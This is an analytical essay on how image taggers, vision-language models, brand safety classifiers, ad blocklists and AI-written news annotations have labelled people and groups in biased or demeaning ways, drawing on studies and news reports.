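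CLIP, a research model that OpenAI released in 2021, labels images without a fixed vocabulary. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe training it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. They found the pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, including every entry in WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet's insulting person categories.

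CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a vector and another that does the same for a piece of text. During training it received 32,768 pictures and their texts at a time and had to work out which belonged together. Training raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of all the false ones. Afterwards, a user can type any list of phrases, and CLIP compares the picture with each. A formula then turns the similarities into shares that add up to 100%:

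$$p_k=\frac{e^{\,s\cos(v,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\cos(v,t_j)}}$$

*v* is the picture's vector, *t* with a subscript is the vector of a phrase, and *s* is a scaling factor learned in training, which OpenAI capped at 100. A large *s* turns small differences in similarity into large differences in share. In this invented example, *s* is 100 and the picture is a photograph of a boy.

| Phrase | Similarity to the picture | Share with two phrases | Share with "child" added |
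|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | 0.22 | 26.9% | 1.7% |
| "suspicious person" | 0.23 | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| "child" | 0.26 | not on the list | 93.6% |

The picture is equally similar to "suspicious person" in both runs, but that phrase's share drops sharply when a better phrase is added to the list. The formula also has no "none of these" option, so a user who offers only bad descriptions of someone will get one of them back.

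### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google's Photos app, released in May 2015, tagged people's private pictures so that they could search them. Within a couple of months, Jacky Alciné, a software developer in New York, found that it had labelled photographs of him and a friend, both of them Black, "gorillas". BBC News' *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quoted a Google executive, Yonatan Zunger, who promised longer-term work on words that need care in photographs of people and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces. The app often mistook one species for another, and had also been tagging dogs as horses that spring, but mislabelling a dog did not harm anyone's standing.

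Google's immediate fix was to stop Google Photos from using the label "gorilla". For Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters loaded 40,000 pictures into the app, including many of animals, and searched for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". They got no results, and Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked. Searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of men and women.

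Google later extended the block to other apes and monkeys. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) describes a test with 44 pictures in which Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no baboons, orangutans or other apes or monkeys. A Google spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app behaved much the same way, and Apple declined to comment.

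By then the software may have been able to recognise gorillas, even though the block kept it from labelling them. Google Lens, a separate product for searching by picture, did not label a gorilla either, but it returned photographs of other gorillas when given a photograph of one. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, guessed that Google and Apple could now tell apes from people but did not want to risk their reputations on it. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, defended removing the label, at least for a while, because people rarely need to search for a gorilla. That seems right for family albums, but a wildlife magazine using the same software in its picture archive would lose more from the missing label.

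The May 2023 test is the latest known check on apes, and Google has since combined the old search with its Gemini language models. *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (Android Authority, August 2026) reported a user's complaint that the app refused searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana", while "hemp" brought up the pictures. The complaint shows that some searches of private photographs still fail because of the word typed, but it doesn't show whether "gorilla" is still one of those words.

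Google never disclosed which pictures it had trained the 2015 tagger on, how high the "gorillas" label had scored, or how many other people had received it. The usual explanation comes from two unnamed former employees, who told The New York Times that the training data had too few photographs of Black people and that too few staff had tried the feature before its release. The shortage of photographs would explain why the software was bad at recognising Alciné and his friend as people, but not why the app didn't require a much higher score before applying such a label to a picture that might contain a person. The problem was evidently not limited to one app, since a person familiar with a later incident told the newspaper that Google's Nest security camera had mistaken some Black people for animals in internal tests, and that the company fixed the fault before customers had access.

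### Facebook's prompt under a newspaper video

In June 2020 the Daily Mail posted a video on Facebook. According to NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'*, it showed a white man apparently calling the police about a group of Black men celebrating a birthday, followed by an unrelated clip of officers arresting a Black tenant at his own home. More than a year later, in 2021, a viewer saw an automatic prompt asking whether to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The viewer's friend Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, published a screenshot. The New York Times then reported that the video had nothing to do with monkeys or other primates, in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

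Facebook apologised for what it called an unacceptable error. In BBC News' *Facebook apology as AI labels black men 'primates'*, a representative said the company had "disabled the entire topic-recommendation feature" while it looked for the cause. Google, by contrast, had removed only one word from its tagger.

Facebook never disclosed what the investigation found. It did not say whether the topic came from the video's pictures, sound or title, or from the habits of its viewers, and each would need a different fix. It also did not say how many viewers saw the prompt or when it first appeared. Humans are primates, so a topic list arranged by species could conceivably have produced the label without the software misreading any faces. In that case, videos of white men should have brought up the same prompt, which Facebook could easily have checked.

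Whatever the cause, the prompt was demeaning in Katzman and colleagues' sense, and its placement under a report of a white man treating Black men as a threat made it worse. But a single incident doesn't show how often the software makes such mistakes. Mitchell's point about Google also applies to Facebook, which has so many billions of users that even a mistake that happens to one person in a billion will come to light. To find out whether software systematically labels groups differently, researchers have to test it on comparable pictures of each group.

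### The tags on members of Congress

*Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) tested Google Cloud Vision, a public product also popular with researchers, on official portraits of members of the US Congress that began in 2017. The portraits are closely comparable because everyone in them has the same job, wears business clothes and faces the camera. The study also used pictures that the same politicians had posted on Twitter, and at least three crowd workers checked the labels on each of 9,250 of the Twitter pictures.

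The workers judged most of the labels that Google's service applied to be correct, and the service hardly ever detected a person where they saw none. Its results for men and women differed in what it left out and in which of the correct labels it chose.

| Google Cloud Vision | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits in which it detected the woman or man | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| Twitter pictures in which it detected the women or men that workers saw | 25.8% | 45.3% |
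| Labels per portrait about the body and looks | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Labels per portrait about occupation | 3 | 4.7 |
| Portraits labelled "smile" | over 90% | under 25% |
| Portraits with a smile, by a researcher's count | 91% | 86% |

Some of the gap in labels is accurate, because men and women look different in these portraits. No congressman had long hair, and no congresswoman wore a necktie. Schwemmer and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which counts a tagger as biased if it labels something more often for one group when that thing is equally present in both. Hair is a fair example, because by their count women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have any visible. Google's tagger applied the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and very few of the men.

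The figures for smiling are weaker evidence, although they look even more damning. One of the researchers tried to count the smiles and kept finding smirks and other borderline cases, and the team advises against using the label at all. The occupation labels are stronger evidence. The only occupation that Google gave to women more often than to men was "television presenter", although every person in the set was a legislator.

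Two competing public services had similar faults. Amazon's Rekognition labelled some congresswomen "girl", "teen" and "kid", though nobody in the set was younger than 34. Microsoft's service put "kitchen" and "cake" on portraits that contained neither. The researchers repeated the analysis of Google's labels for ethnicity and found no substantial effect, so the result concerns gender and isn't evidence of racial bias.

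Correct tags chosen this way can distort research on the media. About 5% of the pictures tweeted by congresswomen got the label "girl", compared with 1.5% of those tweeted by congressmen. Some of those "girls" could be the politicians themselves, so a political scientist might wrongly conclude that the women were posting more pictures of children. The same mistake could occur in any study that used such tags to compare how newspapers picture women and men.

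These findings describe the services as of 2020. Before the study appeared, Google had removed the feature that classified people as men or women, and the researchers warned that any later change to the software could reduce the biases or create others.

### Twenty-one phrases for 10,000 faces

OpenAI tested CLIP for the kind of mistake that Google Photos had made. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) used 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces that its makers sorted into two genders and seven races. CLIP chose among 21 phrases for each face. Fourteen combined a race and a gender. The testers added "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan".

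| FairFace category | Crime-related phrase | Non-human phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The right-hand column shows the same kind of error as in Google Photos. Six years after Google's apology, another company's software, CLIP, assigned a non-human phrase to Black faces almost twice as often as to those of any other group. The published figures combine the four phrases, so they do not show how many of these faces CLIP labelled as gorillas and how many as animals.

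White faces had the highest rate in the crime column, contrary to the stereotype. The list of labels may explain this. People writing web captions rarely mention that a man is white, so labels containing "white" may match these pictures poorly, making "suspicious person" a more likely match. OpenAI did not test this. If this is the reason, the column measures the weakness of the competing labels as much as any link between a face and crime, and adding plain "man" and "woman" to the list could give quite different results. I would not read much into the ranking of groups in that column, in either direction.

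Age also affected the results, and here OpenAI did change the list of labels. CLIP had chosen a crime-related or non-human label for 35.0% of children aged three to nine. Radford and colleagues report that the figure fell to 4.3% when they added only the word "child" to the list and ran the same model on the same photographs. It fell from 29.5% to 14.7% for ages 10 to 19 and hardly changed for people in their thirties. Whoever writes the list can therefore cause or prevent many of the insulting labels without changing the model, although a better list would not remove whatever CLIP learned about Black faces.

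Agarwal and colleagues also gave CLIP the portraits of members of Congress and a list of 300 occupations. With a threshold of 4%, the leading labels for both sexes were reasonable, such as "lawmaker". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An even split across 300 occupations would give each a share of 0.33%, so the lower threshold included labels that scored barely above that. No sensible picture desk would display these labels, but a search engine that ranks every picture by its score could still use them, and a search for "housekeeper" would then tend to bring up congresswomen before congressmen.

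CLIP was a research model, but OpenAI published it for anyone to build on. It is unsettled whether the pattern in its 2021 results persists in the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. The old test would not transfer directly, because CLIP had to pick one of 21 phrases, while a current model that writes its own description can call someone "a man in a grey shirt". A fair repeat would need to test both forced choice and free description on the same faces.

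### Counting faces in the news

Some researchers label people's race and gender to find out whom the news leaves out. Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019) explains that the center used software on thousands of pictures from Google searches and from news posts on Facebook because sorting them by hand is slow. It also warns that such systems can make more errors on darker-skinned faces.

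In a later study, *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias*, Ibrahim, Zaffar and colleagues (2024) collected 123,337 images (123,227 according to their methods section) from two American outlets, the New York Times and Fox News. The images date from 2012 to 2022 and come from the food, travel, sport and arts pages, so the results do not cover photographs of crime or politics. The researchers built a tool for the study that finds each face, uses two different networks to convert it into two vectors, and averages the outputs of two classifiers.

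In all four subjects at both outlets, men outnumbered women and white people were a large majority. In sport, men made up 89% of the people pictured by Fox and 81.5% of those pictured by the Times. The researchers made 20 comparisons of how often the two outlets showed a given minority in a given subject. The Times showed the minority more often in 13 comparisons and Fox in one. The exception was Black people in sport, who accounted for 33% of Fox's pictures and 25% of the Times's.

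How far to trust these numbers depends on the group. The gender labels agreed with the majority of five human coders 98% of the time. The race classifier was right about 75% of the faces in its main test, and much less reliable for Latinx people (the study's term). It recognised 62% of them, and the published figures imply that it also labelled about 8% of everyone else Latinx. Errors of this size distort a count in a predictable way:

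$$m=rp+f(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the group's true share of the pictures, *r* the share of its members that the classifier recognises, *f* the share of other people it wrongly labels as members, and *m* the share it reports. If 50 of an outlet's 1,000 pictures showed Latinx people, the classifier would recognise 31 of them and mislabel about 77 others as Latinx, so it would report nearly 11% instead of 5%. At an outlet where the true share was 10%, it would report about 13.5%. The reported gap between the outlets would be less than three points instead of five, but the second outlet would still have the higher share.

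The comparison between the Times and Fox is therefore more reliable than either outlet's figures alone, provided that the classifier makes the same errors on both. It may not if their pictures differ in size, lighting or the other groups they show. The claim that minorities are "under-represented" also requires a standard for how often they ought to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues mainly compare groups with one another and the outlets with each other. A small minority will appear less often than the majority even in proportionate coverage, and the Black share of pictures in Fox's sports pages, a third, is well above the Black share of the US population.

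### The charge of reifying race

The more basic complaint is that no classifier, however accurate, should assign races to faces. A tool that sorts people into seven races and two genders treats race and gender as if they were natural categories every time it labels someone. The CLIP researchers used the same categories and conceded that FairFace leaves out large groups entirely, "effectively erasing such categories". Ibrahim and colleagues list the fixed categories among the limitations of their study.

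Schwemmer and colleagues offer the best defence of labelling people by perceived gender or race. They accept that appearance is a poor guide to gender identity, but hold that it can be a good guide to the stereotypes that other people, and software, apply. Newspaper readers usually see a stranger's face without knowing how that person identifies, so a study of what readers see can reasonably count perceived race. Refusing to count can also leave people out of research. Schwemmer and colleagues describe a study of legislators' pictures that avoided biased software by dropping all women and all members of racial minorities from its data.

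This defence works only if the results are described as perceptions, and perceptions of race vary. Agreement among the five coders who checked the news pictures was 0.90 for gender and 0.62 for race, where 1 means perfect agreement. A classifier that gives each face one label hides that disagreement. Reporting a range, or the share of coders who chose each group, would show it.

In the same study, the researchers also used GPT-4 to identify the race of victims and perpetrators in articles. In 73% of the Times articles with an Asian victim, the perpetrator was Asian too. Their examples include tensions between China and Taiwan and between Pakistan and India. These are disputes between states, and recording them as Asians harming Asians turns foreign news into a statement about a race. The study also listed "Indian" as a separate group from "Asian".

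The counts from the photographs are worth having despite the charge. The imbalance between men and women is too large for the classifier's errors to explain, and hardly anyone could have sorted ten years of pictures by hand. The race figures support a cautious comparison of the two outlets, but little more detailed than that. A total for a whole newspaper also does less harm than a tag stored with each photograph, because it doesn't show which race the classifier assigned to a particular person. The risk grows when the classifiers are used in other settings. Ibrahim and colleagues have published theirs and suggest using them to study diversity programmes at universities, where researchers could ask people how they identify.

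## Advertising safety ratings of news articles

A brand safety rating is an assessment for advertisers of whether a page is suitable for their advertisements. Readers never see it, but it affects how much the page earns. It differs from a toxicity score in that even a carefully written report can get a bad rating for covering a murder.

### How a rating stops a bid

Integral Ad Science (IAS), DoubleVerify and, until 2024, Oracle have supplied many of the ratings for news sites. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) describes how these services work. The service collects a page's text and details such as its title. Its software, which combines language-processing models and hand-written rules, gives the page a risk level in each of several categories, such as crime, drugs or hate speech. The service then stores the result.

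When a reader opens the page, an automatic auction often decides which advertisement appears. Each advertiser's bidding program checks the page's rating and makes no bid if the page falls into a category the advertiser wants to avoid. A brewer, for example, might exclude articles about drunk driving but accept other crime stories. This happens between the companies' servers, where outsiders cannot see it. If the advertiser has bought space directly from the publisher, the page's code can fetch the rating and pass it to the software that chooses the advertisement, and researchers can read the rating in that code.

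A publisher may still sell advertising space when a bad rating drives some bidders away, but at a lower price. If three advertisers would pay $5, $4 and $1 for the same space and the rating makes the first two drop out, the publisher can sell it for no more than $1. An executive at CHEQ, a company that checks advertising placements, said in 41NBC's *Ad blacklists cost LGBTQ news sites revenue, study says* that smaller brands buy the space larger ones pass on, and pay less for it.

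### Keyword lists and learned classifiers

Many advertisers rate pages with both keyword lists and learned classifiers. In the older keyword method, an advertiser or its agency lists words to avoid, and software rejects any page that contains one of them. A learned classifier scores the page as a whole, so in principle it can distinguish an article about a film shoot from one about a shooting.

Keyword lists ignore context. The publisher Hearst complained that software regularly flagged articles about Meghan Markle because "Duchess of Sussex" contains "sex", according to CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019). Lists also go out of date. Some advertisers were still avoiding the word "Manchester" two years after the 2017 bombing there.

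AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories* (2026) describes a test by Reuters and IAS of how much news such lists exclude. IAS took pages from the Reuters website that its own classifier had cleared and found that 54% of the news pages and 4.27% of the lifestyle pages would trigger a typical keyword list. The lifestyle pages that would trigger the list were popular and accounted for 13.5% of the advertisements shown in that section. One was about the filming of *The Devil Wears Prada 2* and had the word "shot" in its web address.

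The test involved no live advertising campaigns, so it does not show how much money Reuters lost. It also used IAS's classifier as the standard of safety, which IAS sells as a replacement for keyword lists. The companies disagree about how much the lists still matter. IAS says that keywords alone block 0.25% of advertisements on its platform, while a Reuters manager believes that most advertisers use extensive lists. Both could be right, because the IAS figure covers far more than news and leaves out pages that another setting would have blocked anyway.

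### One label, two harms

PinkNews, a British LGBT news site, ran a story about Ruth Hunt, the former head of the charity Stonewall, joining the House of Lords. The story used the word "lesbian" six times, which was enough for keyword lists to block it, according to PinkNews' *‘Lesbians’, ‘bisexuals’ and ‘same-sex marriages’ are being blacklisted as unsafe for advertisers* (2019). Advertisers list the word to avoid pornography.

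This rating demeans lesbians by treating an article about a politician as though it were pornographic, and PinkNews also loses bids because of it. Either harm can occur without the other. For example, the rating would be just as demeaning if smaller advertisers bid enough that PinkNews lost no money.

The harm could also reach readers, who do not see the rating itself. An executive at News UK, which publishes The Times and The Sun, told CHEQ they had heard that some smaller publishers were changing their wording to avoid the lists. This is hearsay, but a site that stopped using the word "lesbian" to keep its advertisers would make lesbians less visible to its readers.

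### The 73% figure for PinkNews

The best-known figure in this debate is that keyword lists would have blocked 73% of PinkNews's safe articles. It comes from a simulation by CHEQ, a vendor whose own service competes with keyword lists. CHEQ obtained a standard list of 2,000 words and ran it against 225 neutral or positive articles from 15 news sites, all from 18 July 2019 (Murphy, 2019, *Brands blocked from advertising next to Top Gun and Salvation Army*). It did not record any advertiser refusing a page.

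The sample works out at 15 articles per site, and every percentage in CHEQ's *Brand Safety Blocklist Report* corresponds to a whole number of articles out of 15, so the 73% is almost certainly 11 articles. The Advocate, an American LGBTQ site, was also at 73%. The sports site Bleacher Report was at 67%, just one article fewer. Its rate was high because words such as "shoot" are common in sports reports.

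Across all 15 sites, the list blocked 57% of the safe articles. Leaving out the two LGBTQ sites lowers this to about 55%. The gap between 55% and the LGBTQ sites' 73% may well be real, since the list contained words such as "lesbian", but 30 articles from a single day are too few to measure it. CHEQ also reported in *How keyword blacklists are killing the past* that a list of this kind blocked 75% of safe articles about history.

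By January 2020, the World Federation of Advertisers was presenting the figure without these qualifications in *The Economic Costs of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2020), as the share of safe LGBT news blocked for LGBTQ+ publishers in general.

CHEQ's estimate that keyword lists cost American news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019 is weaker still. CHEQ describes starting from $12 billion of digital advertising on news sites. It assumed that keyword lists governed 80% of this, that 40% of the pages were safe, and that the lists blocked 57% of those safe pages:

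$$12\times0.80\times0.40\times0.57\approx2.2$$

This comes to $2.2 billion, not $2.8 billion. Leaving out the 80% gives $2.7 billion, much closer to the published total. The calculation also assumes that a blocked page earns nothing, although the CHEQ executive said that smaller brands take the space. The estimate is still repeated, for example in Fortune's *Advertising in news is good business despite brand safety fearmongering* (2025). The estimate covers all news publishers and does not show how much of the loss fell on those serving minorities.

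### What minority publishers report losing

In Digiday's *Black-owned publishers say they still suffer from discriminatory keyword blocklists, miscategorized content*, from about late 2023, executives at half a dozen Black-owned publishers reported that advertisers' settings at times blocked between 15% and 37% of their traffic. Keyword blocklists flagged one article about a Black fashion shoot because it contained the words "Black" and "shoot". Lists also included "dope", "killer" and "slay", which are words of praise in Black American slang.

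The most specific account of lost income concerns a site whose name includes "bomb", another such word. A pharmaceutical company's blocklist blocked the whole site, and the publisher noticed only when the company's ad campaign was half over. Fixing the problem took almost a week. The campaign fell short of its target, and the company did not renew its contract.

Classifiers also drew complaints. One service marked an article on a site for historically Black colleges as unsafe for advertising. The article was about homecoming, the annual reunion of former students, and the publisher never found out why it was marked unsafe.

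A change DoubleVerify made in 2023 is better evidence than these recollections. It worked with Group Black, which sells advertising for Black-owned publishers, to rate pages separately instead of relying on one rating for a whole site. This opened up nearly 15% of Group Black's advertising space. If advertisers kept the same rules, the site-wide ratings had been blocking that space. However, the figure comes from the two companies, and there is no comparison with other publishers, which might have gained as much from the same change.

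A high rate of blocking also does not necessarily mean a loss of income. In the article reporting CHEQ's findings, PinkNews announced that its monthly revenue had risen 300% in a year. Publishers can also lose advertisers for reasons unrelated to labels. The Guardian (2025) reported that Gay Times, a British magazine, had lost more than £5 million in expected advertising, which its head blamed on a US campaign against diversity programmes.

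### "Black Lives Matter" in Google Ads

The best evidence that advertising software has treated groups differently comes from a 2021 investigation of YouTube by The Markup, an American news organisation. It examined Google Ads, a public product that lets advertisers search by phrase for YouTube videos and channels to advertise on. This search tool does not rate news articles.

The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* describes how its journalists tested which terms Google blocked. Four advocacy groups suggested 175 terms connected with racial justice and representation, which the journalists narrowed to 62. They ran these, along with comparable terms, through the software behind the ad placement search box, which responded differently to a blocked term than to one with no matching videos. In November 2020, Google was blocking 17 of the 62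 terms and partly blocking another three, or 32% in all.

| Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|
| "Black Lives Matter" | "White lives matter", "all lives matter" |
| "Black power" | "White power" |
| "Muslim fashion" | "Christian fashion", "Jewish fashion" |
| "Muslim parenting" | "Christian parenting" |

These comparisons change little except the group named, so a general policy of avoiding controversy cannot explain the different results. If anything, "White power" is the more controversial phrase. The pattern had exceptions, as Google allowed "Black girls matter" and blocked "Christian" on its own. Simple text matching may explain much of this. Removing the spaces from a blocked phrase got round the block in 13 of 17 cases, which would be odd if a classifier were evaluating meaning.

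Google declined to answer questions about the blocks. The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* notes that Google's published policy forbids advertisers to target people by "identity and belief", partly because such targeting could stigmatise them. The risk of stigma is a reasonable ground for blocking "Muslim fashion", but it applies equally to "Christian fashion".

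Google removed the differences by blocking more terms. While the journalists were still interviewing experts, it began blocking "fashion" and "parenting" in combination with any of the four religions they had checked. After they presented their findings, it blocked "White lives matter" and "White power". It also blocked 32 more of the 62 terms, including "Black excellence" and "civil rights", which raised the share blocked from 32% to 83.9%. These changes made it even harder for companies to find and advertise on videos about racial justice, which the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's told The Markup it wanted to do.

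Google's block on searches for "Black Lives Matter" hid news reports by NBC and an Australian public broadcaster, as well as a video attacking the movement. Google was therefore keeping advertisers away from the subject, regardless of a video's viewpoint. The Markup did not measure whether the videos lost income. Google also changed the software's responses so that a new block looked the same as a search with no results, so nobody could repeat the test.

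### Three services and the same articles

Smith and colleagues collected 4,352 news articles from 51 popular sites and found advertising safety ratings in the code of 3,219. At least one service had rated 1,416 of these (43.99%) unsafe.

The paper came out in 2026, but the ratings probably date from about September 2024. Smith and colleagues do not give a collection date. One of the articles reported an early casualty count from the exploding pagers in Lebanon, which went off on 17 September 2024. According to PPC Land's *Oracle announces end of life for advertising products and services*, Oracle closed its advertising business on 30 September, so its service, one of the three, no longer exists.

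| Service | Categories | Articles rated | Rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10 | 1,053 | 234 (22%) |
| DoubleVerify | 17 | 1,261 | 448 (36%) |
| IAS | 29 | 1,666 | 895 (54%) |

IAS usually gives no overall verdict, so the researchers counted an article as unsafe if IAS had marked even a low risk in any category, including "politics" and "pop culture". This definition is broad, so 43.99% is not the share of news that advertisers refuse. The Reuters test treated pages with a low or medium risk as cleared, so the same page could be unsafe in one study and safe in the other.

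When exactly two rating services had rated an article, they disagreed on its overall safety in 23% of cases. For hate speech, the researchers could compare only Oracle and IAS. At least one of the two had marked 31 articles as containing hate speech, but only one of them had marked 27 of those articles (87%).

That percentage leaves out all the articles in which neither service found hate speech. Smith and colleagues therefore also used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

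$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the share of articles on which the services disagreed, and $D_e$ is the share expected if they had assigned the same number of marks at random. Suppose both services had rated 400 articles and disagreed on 27, so $D_o$ is 6.75%. Together they gave 35 hate-speech marks, which would produce disagreement on about 8.4% of the articles if assigned at random, and this is $D_e$. Alpha is then 0.19, the figure in the paper. Researchers normally want at least 0.8. The two services would have agreed on 93% of the articles, but mostly because hate speech was rare in them.

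Some ratings were plainly wrong. IAS rated an article about an update to Samsung phones as high risk for drugs, and one about plans for an Arizona highway as medium risk for adult content. DoubleVerify did not mark the article on the pagers for death and injury, though it reported nine deaths. IAS's ratings were also inconsistent. It found a risk under "Adult" or "Sexual Content" in 179 articles, but rated 155 of them safe in one category and unsafe in the other.

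### Unreliable ratings and prejudiced ratings

Smith and colleagues did not compare coverage of different social groups. They mention a New Yorker article about "Black Identity" that Oracle marked as unsafe and related to crime, and call this unsettling, but they had too few relevant articles to draw a conclusion. Their sample includes The Root, a Black news site. IAS rated 18 of its 30 articles unsafe (60%), compared with 62% across general news sites. The two rates are similar, but 30 articles are too few to rule out a difference.

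Services can disagree without prejudice because they define their categories differently. The industry body that had offered a common framework closed in August 2024 after a lawsuit from X, formerly Twitter. Agreement does not rule out prejudice either. If all three services marked every article containing "lesbian" as adult content, they would agree perfectly on those articles. The 87% figure is therefore good evidence that hate-speech ratings were unreliable, but it is not evidence that they were biased against a particular group. To show bias, researchers would have to compare ratings of equally harmless articles about different groups, or change only the group in the same article, much as The Markup did with search terms.

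The evidence on keyword lists is more direct, because some lists name groups. A British publisher said that "black", "LGBTQ" and "Muslim" often appeared on lists and had been added five years earlier, according to Digiday's *‘Time to put their money where their mouth is’* (2020). AdExchanger's *Check My Ads Opens Shop To Audit Broken Brand Safety Strategies* reported that some advertisers excluded the term "Black people" during the protests over George Floyd's killing. It is unclear how common such entries are today. The manager of a rival tool told Digiday that the cause was more often laziness or ignorance than malice, which is plausible when nobody has looked at a list for years. Such entries can lower a group's standing even when no harm was intended.

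Better classifiers should reduce mistakes like the one about the fashion shoot, but they will not help where the category is the problem. IAS has a category for "Sensitive Social Issues". Chris Kenna, who runs a network that sells advertising for minority publishers, warned that a "social issues" setting can block 95% of LGBTQ+ media if an advertiser sets it too high (AdMonsters' *LGBTQIA Publishers Continue to Face Ad Spend Inequality*). The 95% is his own estimate and he has a stake in the issue, but his reasoning is sound because an article about same-sex marriage is about a social issue. A more accurate classifier would therefore flag more of these articles.

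### The case for rating pages

Advertisers want these ratings because past ad placements have embarrassed them. In 2017, AT&T, Pepsi and Verizon withdrew from YouTube after finding their advertisements beside extremist or inappropriate videos. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 decision-makers at large advertisers, over 80% of whom were concerned about brand safety. Research on whether bad placements damage a brand is mixed. One experiment found that advertisements were no less effective when shown before "unsafe" YouTube videos, while other studies found harm from offensive surroundings.

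Advertisers are also entitled to choose where their money goes. An airline demeans nobody by keeping its adverts away from reports of plane crashes, and an excellent article can still be a poor place to advertise holidays. This defence is much weaker when the list of terms an advertiser avoids includes the name of a group of people.

The rating companies largely accept the criticism of keyword lists. DoubleVerify has promised to review clients' lists and warn them about outdated ones, and says that it checks keywords only against a page's web address, not the article's text (AdExchanger's *Forget the FUD*). DoubleVerify and IAS still offer keyword blocking because clients want the choice. DoubleVerify's marketing chief told Digiday that the training of its classifier prevents a single slang word from changing a whole page's rating. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the models are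 secret. Many advertisers also seem to have doubts. In a survey reported by Fortune, 84% of executives said that their organisations applied brand safety rules, but 57% thought it a mistake to apply them to all news.

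## Summaries, viewpoint labels and alerts written by software

Integral Ad Science rates articles in 29 categories, so a critic can read the whole list and object to a category such as "Sensitive Social Issues". Software that writes its own descriptions has no such list. A language model that writes a twenty-token summary, choosing each token from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about $10^{94}$ possible outputs. Almost all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for anyone to check in advance.

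Blocking words is also less effective for written descriptions than for labels. Google could stop its Photos app from applying "gorilla" because the label was one entry in a vocabulary, but a description can demean a group without using any word that a company would think to block. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"*, typed "I'm alone with an African" into Google, whose AI Overviews feature writes an answer above the search results. It advised them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. The advice contains no offensive words, but it is insulting because it was given in response to someone's origin. AI Overviews is a public product, though a handful of searches by journalists cannot show how often it gives such answers.

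Framing and omission also matter more in a sentence than in a one-word label. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) warns that "there are plenty of ways to be deceptive using only true facts". Stray proposes asking people on each side of a controversy whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. By this test, the best answer is the one with the highest approval among those that each side approves of equally. A summary that 70% of each side approves of beats one that 90% of one side and 60% of the other approve of, even though the second has a higher average.

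Presenting opposing views works best for disputes between two large parties. Someone has to decide which subjects count as controversies and who the sides are, and a minority described in a story may not be counted as a side. The Los Angeles Times ran into this problem within a day of adding software-written opposing views to its opinion pieces.

### The note under the Klan column

The Los Angeles Times launched its Insights feature on 3 March 2025. Readers of an opinion piece could press a button to see a political label, a summary and a list of "different views on the topic". TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reported that one outside company, Particle, helped produce the political labels and another, Perplexity, identified the ideas in each piece. No editor or journalist reviewed the results before publication. Patrick Soon-Shiong, the newspaper's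 owner, described the system differently to CNN, saying that the newspaper's own publishing software worked out a story's bias word by word (Reilly, in *The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK*).

One of the first pieces to get the feature was a 25 February column by Gustavo Arellano. It marked a hundred years since Anaheim, a city south-east of Los Angeles, removed Ku Klux Klan members from its council, and argued that the city should not forget them. Under "different views on the topic", Insights added that local histories "occasionally frame" the Klan of the 1920s as coming out of "white Protestant culture" at a time of social change, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". Another note was about a complaint that dwelling on the Klan distracts from the diverse city Anaheim has become. Futurism mentions one more, about a local view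 that there was no "formal proof" of how bad the Klan had been.

Ryan Mac, a New York Times reporter, posted screenshots, and the Los Angeles Times removed Insights from the column on 4 March. Later that day, Soon-Shiong told CNN that he had seen neither the column nor the notes. He said that removing the notes showed the system had "checks and balances". The newspaper left Insights running on other opinion pieces.

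The sentence about local histories can be read in two ways. Its last four words, "minimizing its ideological threat", most naturally describe the histories, in which case the sentence criticises them for playing down the Klan. To a reader who skims past those words, the sentence reads as an excuse for the Klan. News reports left the words out, so many people never saw them. CNN quoted the sentence only as far as "hate-driven movement" and presented it as the tool's own view of the Klan. Deseret News, quoting Forbes, likewise said that the commentary had tried to frame the Klan as a cultural response.

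Hector Becerra, the newspaper's managing editor, complained about this coverage at a staff meeting in April. He said the sentence "did not defend the KKK", but it was so passive and "almost, like, backwards" that some people misread it as too soft (TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter*).

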